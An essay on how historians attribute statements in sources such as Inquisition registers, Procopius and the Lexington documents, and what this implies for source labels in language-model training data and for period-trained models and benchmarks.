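The words in the registers of the Inquisition, the church courts that prosecuted heresy, are hard to attribute because several people shaped every sentence. In many medieval registers, the suspect spoke the local language and a clerk wrote down the answers in Latin, in the third person.

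In an invented example, a woman tells the court, "My neighbour took him in. I only gave him bread." The clerk writes that when she was asked whether she had received a heretic in her house, she said that her neighbour had received him and that she gave him bread. The woman never used the word "heretic", which comes from the question. And because the clerk changed "I" to "she", a reader can't tell which woman gave the bread. Clerks often added *ipsa testis*, "the witness herself", to show whom the pronoun meant, which is a kind of source label for a single clause.

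The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg spent years studying the records of the Inquisition's trials in Friuli, in north-eastern Italy, where the notaries mostly recorded the answers in Italian. In *Filippo Barbera and Maurizio Catino in Conversation with Carlo Ginzburg* (2026), he recalled that he had at first wanted to recover the victims' voices and attitudes. But he acknowledged in *Some Queries Addressed to Myself* (2013) that the voices of the oppressed reach historians filtered through notaries, judges and chroniclers.

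The most famous defendants Ginzburg studied were the *benandanti*, or "good walkers". They told the court that on certain nights their spirits left their bodies, armed with stalks of fennel, to fight witches for the harvest. The inquisitors had never heard of such people. They had learned that witches flew to gatherings with the devil, so they kept asking about the devil. Within about seventy years, *benandanti* were confessing to attending such gatherings. In *Carlos Ginzburg's Historiographic Battle*, Wesche Lira describes this as forcing the beliefs of an agrarian cult to fit the inquisitors' scheme.

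In his essay "The Inquisitor as Anthropologist", Ginzburg compared the inquisitor to an anthropologist, who also questions people from another culture and writes down what they say. To recover the suspect's side, Ginzburg looks for places where the answer doesn't match the question. If an inquisitor asks about the devil and the suspect talks about fennel, the fennel can't have come from the question. But if the suspect describes exactly the gathering the inquisitor had in mind, nobody can tell whose idea it was.

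Invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that 50 in 100 people who believed in the night battles would describe them in court, but only 1 in 100 of those who did not. Such a description multiplies the odds that the suspect held the belief by 50. Suppose also that 80 in 100 people who believed they had met the devil would confess to it, and so would 60 in 100 of the others, under pressure. A confession then multiplies the odds that the suspect held that belief by only 80/60, or about 1.3. The register is valuable because it often preserves the questions as well as the answers. If the clerk had written down only the answers, both kinds would look like equally strong evidence.

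Not everyone thinks the suspect's voice can be recovered. *Becoming Ethnographic* (2009), a study of the witch-hunting manual *The Hammer of Witches*, is sceptical of microhistorians, who reconstruct a village or a single life from such records and write as if they had been there. It asks whether they have unknowingly taken on the inquisitor's authority and mistaken it for a sense of being present. A mismatch shows only that the inquisitor did not suggest the answer. The clerk still chose the words, and the suspect may have been saying whatever seemed safest.

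This doubt is a convincing objection to any claim that the registers preserve a suspect's own words. It is a weaker objection to the claim that some ideas in the registers did not come from the court, and Ginzburg needed only that claim to show that the *benandanti* had beliefs of their own. Historians can often establish who contributed an idea even when they cannot recover anyone's exact words.

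### Procopius and the two Justinians

Even when historians know for certain who wrote a text, they still have to work out what it proves. Procopius of Caesarea served on the staff of Belisarius, the leading general of the emperor Justinian, who ruled from Constantinople between 527 and 565. In *Buildings*, Procopius praises Justinian as a ruler guided by God. In the *Secret History*, he calls him a demon in human form and repeats a story that palace attendants saw the emperor's head vanish while his body kept walking. Source labels giving the author, language and century would be identical for the two books.

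The genre and the intended readers were different. *Buildings* is a panegyric, a work of formal praise that by convention credited the ruler with almost everything. In one story, the builders of the church of Hagia Sophia fear that an arch will collapse. Justinian, who was not an engineer, tells them to finish it, and it holds. The story is good evidence of what people at court liked to hear, but it gives little reason to think Justinian understood arches.

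The *Secret History* is an invective, a work of formal abuse. Procopius explains at the start that he could not have published such things while the people concerned were alive, because spies would have found him out and he would have died horribly. Writing in secret freed him from having to please the emperor, but he may still have wanted readers to hate the emperor. The book's secrecy therefore doesn't show that it is honest, and it doesn't make the story of the vanishing head any better attested.

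Both books report that Justinian ate and slept very little. *Buildings* presents this as a sign of piety, and the *Secret History* as a sign that he wasn't human. Procopius had opposite reasons for including the habit, so it is probably real and the explanations reflect the genres. The *Secret History* also concedes that Justinian was approachable and even-tempered, which is stronger evidence in an attack than it would be in a eulogy.

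Scholars disagree about what Procopius thought. Averil Cameron, in *Procopius and the Sixth Century* (1985), attributed much of the contrast between his works to genre and argued that one man could have written them all from a single outlook. Anthony Kaldellis, in *Procopius of Caesarea* (2004), read him as a consistent opponent of Justinian whose praise in *Buildings* is insincere. Scholars also disagree about who fortified Dara, a town on the Persian frontier. Procopius credits Justinian with much of the work. Brian Croke and James Crow argued in 1983 that an earlier emperor, Anastasius, was responsible for a good part of it, while Michael Whitby defended Procopius's account. If Croke and Crow are right, Procopius credited the wrong emperor because his genre called for it, even though he was a well-informed contemporary and the book is correctly signed.

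A format label such as "panegyric" would therefore give a reader information about these books that the author's name does not, but the reader still wouldn't know which sentences to believe.

### Historians and students at Lexington

The educational psychologist Sam Wineburg tested whether historians read this way. In *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (Wineburg, 1991), eight historians and eight able high school students said their thoughts aloud as they read the same eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first clash of the American Revolution. The documents included eyewitness accounts, a newspaper report, and passages from a school textbook and Howard Fast's novel *April Morning*.

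Eight historians and eight students each read eight documents. The historians looked at a document's source before reading the text 98% of the time, and the students did so 31% of the time. Most students started reading at the top left of the page and treated the source as one more piece of information when they reached it.

The two groups also trusted different documents. The historians ranked the textbook last, below the novel, because the textbook contradicted accounts from both sides. A student with perfect grades ranked the textbook first, calling it "just reporting the facts". Writing for the American Historical Association, Wineburg (1992) reports that the average correlation between two people's rankings was 0.65 among the historians and 0.14 among the students, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none.

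Knowledge of the period doesn't seem to explain the gap. Four of the historians worked on other subjects, such as medieval or Asian history, and on average could answer only 35% of a set of textbook questions about the Revolution. Two of the students knew more of the answers than one of the historians.

A reader who keeps track of sources can discard a claim that came from an unreliable one. A student noticed that the novel was unreliable, but by the last document he had absorbed details from it anyway. A historian had also picked up an idea from the novel about how the colonists had lined up. When a later document contradicted it, he leafed back, found that it came from the novel, laughed and dropped it. A model that has absorbed a claim in pretraining can't leaf back, unless its developers have trained it to name its sources or connected it to a search engine. It also can't look ahead to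 a source printed at the end of a text, as the historians did.

The experiment was small, and everyone in it had the source information. It shows that historians seek out the source, but not how much worse they would do without it. To measure that, a researcher would have to give some historians the same documents without the source information.

Cowgill and Waring (2017), in *Historical Thinking*, repeated part of the study with seven teachers and six students at an American high school. The teachers considered the source first only three times between them, and the students never did. One student decided that an account took the colonists' side, then reached the citation at the end and found that a British officer had written it. "I was wrong there," he admitted. The same student saw that the passage from the novel dated from 1961 and was puzzled that the narrator's father could have been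 shot in the Revolutionary War. He had read the label correctly but didn't realize the text was fiction, so he couldn't separate the narrator from the novelist.

Historians make mistakes of this sort too. One document was from the diary of Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale College. Stiles wrote that Major Pitcairn, the British commander, had not seen who fired first, "and yet believed the peasants began". One of the historians took "peasants" as a sign that Stiles was a snob, and so did another whom Wineburg had interviewed while preparing the study. Wineburg points out that the word could simply have meant farmers. It also may not have been Stiles's word, because the sentence reports Pitcairn's belief. Cowgill and Waring quote a passage in which Stiles explains that Pitcairn gave this account to a Mr Brown, and that a Governor Sessions passed it on. Any of the four men could have chosen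 the word. Both historians knew that Stiles wrote the diary, but they still treated the word as his.

### What a source label leaves open

The labels researchers have added to training text mostly cover the questions of external criticism, and only some of those. The table applies a historian's questions to Doe's report, including the part where she quotes Roe's statement to the court.

| Question about the report | Does the web address answer it? | Does an author label answer it? | Where else a reader might find out |
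|---|---|---|---|
| Who published it? | yes | no | the top of the page |
| When did Doe write it? | only if the address contains a date | no | the date line |
| Who wrote it? | no | yes | the byline |
| Who says "I hit him twice"? | no | no | the sentence before the quotation |
| Who told the court that it was a night shift? | no | no | the same sentence, if Doe named the witness |
| Did that witness see the attack? | no | no | often nowhere |

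Suppose the report has 20 sentences. Four describe what Doe saw in the courtroom, seven repeat the prosecutor, five repeat the injured colleague and four quote Roe. The label "Author: Jane Doe" names the writer of all 20 sentences, but the source of the claims in only four. A model that used the label to identify the source of every claim would attribute Roe's confession to Doe.

Editors of medieval chronicles labeled smaller units of text. Langlois and Seignobos report that editors in Germany and England used small type for passages the chronicler had borrowed and larger type for the rest. Readers could see at a glance that *Flores historiarum*, a popular English chronicle, is almost entirely borrowed. Old collections of Arab traditions go further and list the people who passed on each report. A label in the same style on one of Doe's sentences might read "Jane Doe, from the prosecutor,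 from the injured colleague".

Labels this fine-grained are burdensome. Langlois and Seignobos recommend taking notes on separate slips and writing the full source on each one, so fifty slips from one book need the same reference fifty times. They suspect that some scholars keep using notebooks just to avoid this chore. Khalifa's team had the same problem when they put a document code after every sentence.

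Most news articles may not need a label on every sentence, because phrases such as "Roe told the court" already identify the speaker and usually remain after cleaning. An author label would supply the missing information about who wrote the article, as long as it made clear that it names the reporter.

### Cleaning the past

Some developers now train models only on old text, so that the models can't know how events turned out. These developers have to decide what to do with the marks that printers, libraries and clerks left on the text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of that text comes from a collection of books that Harvard's library digitised.

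Modern cataloguing notes could reveal later information, so the researchers wrote rules to delete them. The rules remove library stamps, donors' names, publishers' addresses on title pages, and the credits of editors and shorthand writers in the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Shorthand writers turned speech at English trials into a record, roughly as clerks did for the Inquisition. A historian would want to keep their credits, though deleting the whole line at least prevents a model from confusing the shorthand writer with the defendant.

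Leaving such marks in can also cause errors. Luo and colleagues mention another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that outputs "Digitized by Google". The phrase entered the training text just as a reader's marginal note enters a manuscript when a copyist moves it into the main text, and the model learned it as nineteenth-century English. Date cutoffs can also fail. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff, outputs the correct name of the American president of 1936, so its training data must include some later text.

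### Can a model write as someone from 1870?

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how faithfully models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. The benchmark's 866 questions are based on 187 texts, including diaries, textbooks, novels and trial records. Each question comes with a description of the source that the answer should resemble. The model may have to fill a gap in a passage, answer a factual question, write a short text or supply a line for a character in a novel. No type of question asks who wrote a passage or which person in it did something, so the benchmark provides only indirect evidence about misattribution.

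The description matters, for example, when a model is asked how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. The model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist who published a history of the subject in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from a British government commission of 1882, which held that Macaulay's advocacy had decided the matter. Both answers are real opinions from the period, so a model that gives the commission's view as Basu's has misattributed it.

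Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The first, for models whose probabilities they could read, was to check whether the model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Talkie-1930 did best, doing so in 39.5% of the gap-filling questions, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same size trained on web text. Modern models often gave a wrong answer a higher probability because it was in modern English.

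The researchers also had models write their own answers and used Claude models to help score them. This reversed the ranking. The table gives scores out of 100. For the writing tasks, the researchers set the scale so that authentic passages average 90.

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing tasks | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, trained to follow instructions | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
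| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong source descriptions | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

In the fourth row, the most useful one here, the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that GPT-5.4 had the right question but the wrong source. Its score fell by 6.2 points for filling gaps, 7.2 for knowledge and 13.7 for writing, where the social setting matters most. When the researchers compared scores with human judgments, a 10-point gap on the writing tasks corresponded to readers preferring the better answer 5 percentage points more often. A 13.7-point gap would therefore mean that readers preferred the answer with the right source about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no preference.

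So the model does use information about a source when the prompt supplies it. But the experiment compares a true description with a false one without testing the case of no description. Some of the drop may therefore have happened because the false description did harm, rather than because the true one was missing. The experiment also tests labels only at inference time, so it can't show what labels in pretraining would add.

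Training only on old text in effect gives the whole collection one broad label, "before 1931", which doesn't teach a model to tell the decades apart. When the researchers estimated the date of each answer from its style, the estimates for the instruction-following version of Talkie-1930 were 12.6 years too late on average, while those for GPT-6 Astra were 4 years too late. This is probably because Talkie's training text contains more books from the later decades. Adding the publication year to the top of each training text might correct this, but the benchmark doesn't compare models trained with and without dates.

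The strongest models err instead by exaggerating. Characters in their nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and the women can become excessively pious. The model has identified the period but not the individual speaker. A novelist in 1870 gave a servant, a banker and a clergyman different ways of speaking, which can't be worked out from the book's date alone.

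When the researchers showed reasoning models their own poor answers beside authentic ones, the models picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. They evidently learned more about how people of the period wrote than they use in their own answers. Historians also find it easier to criticise a statement than to avoid making a careless one, so Langlois and Seignobos wanted students to practise the questions until asking them became a habit.
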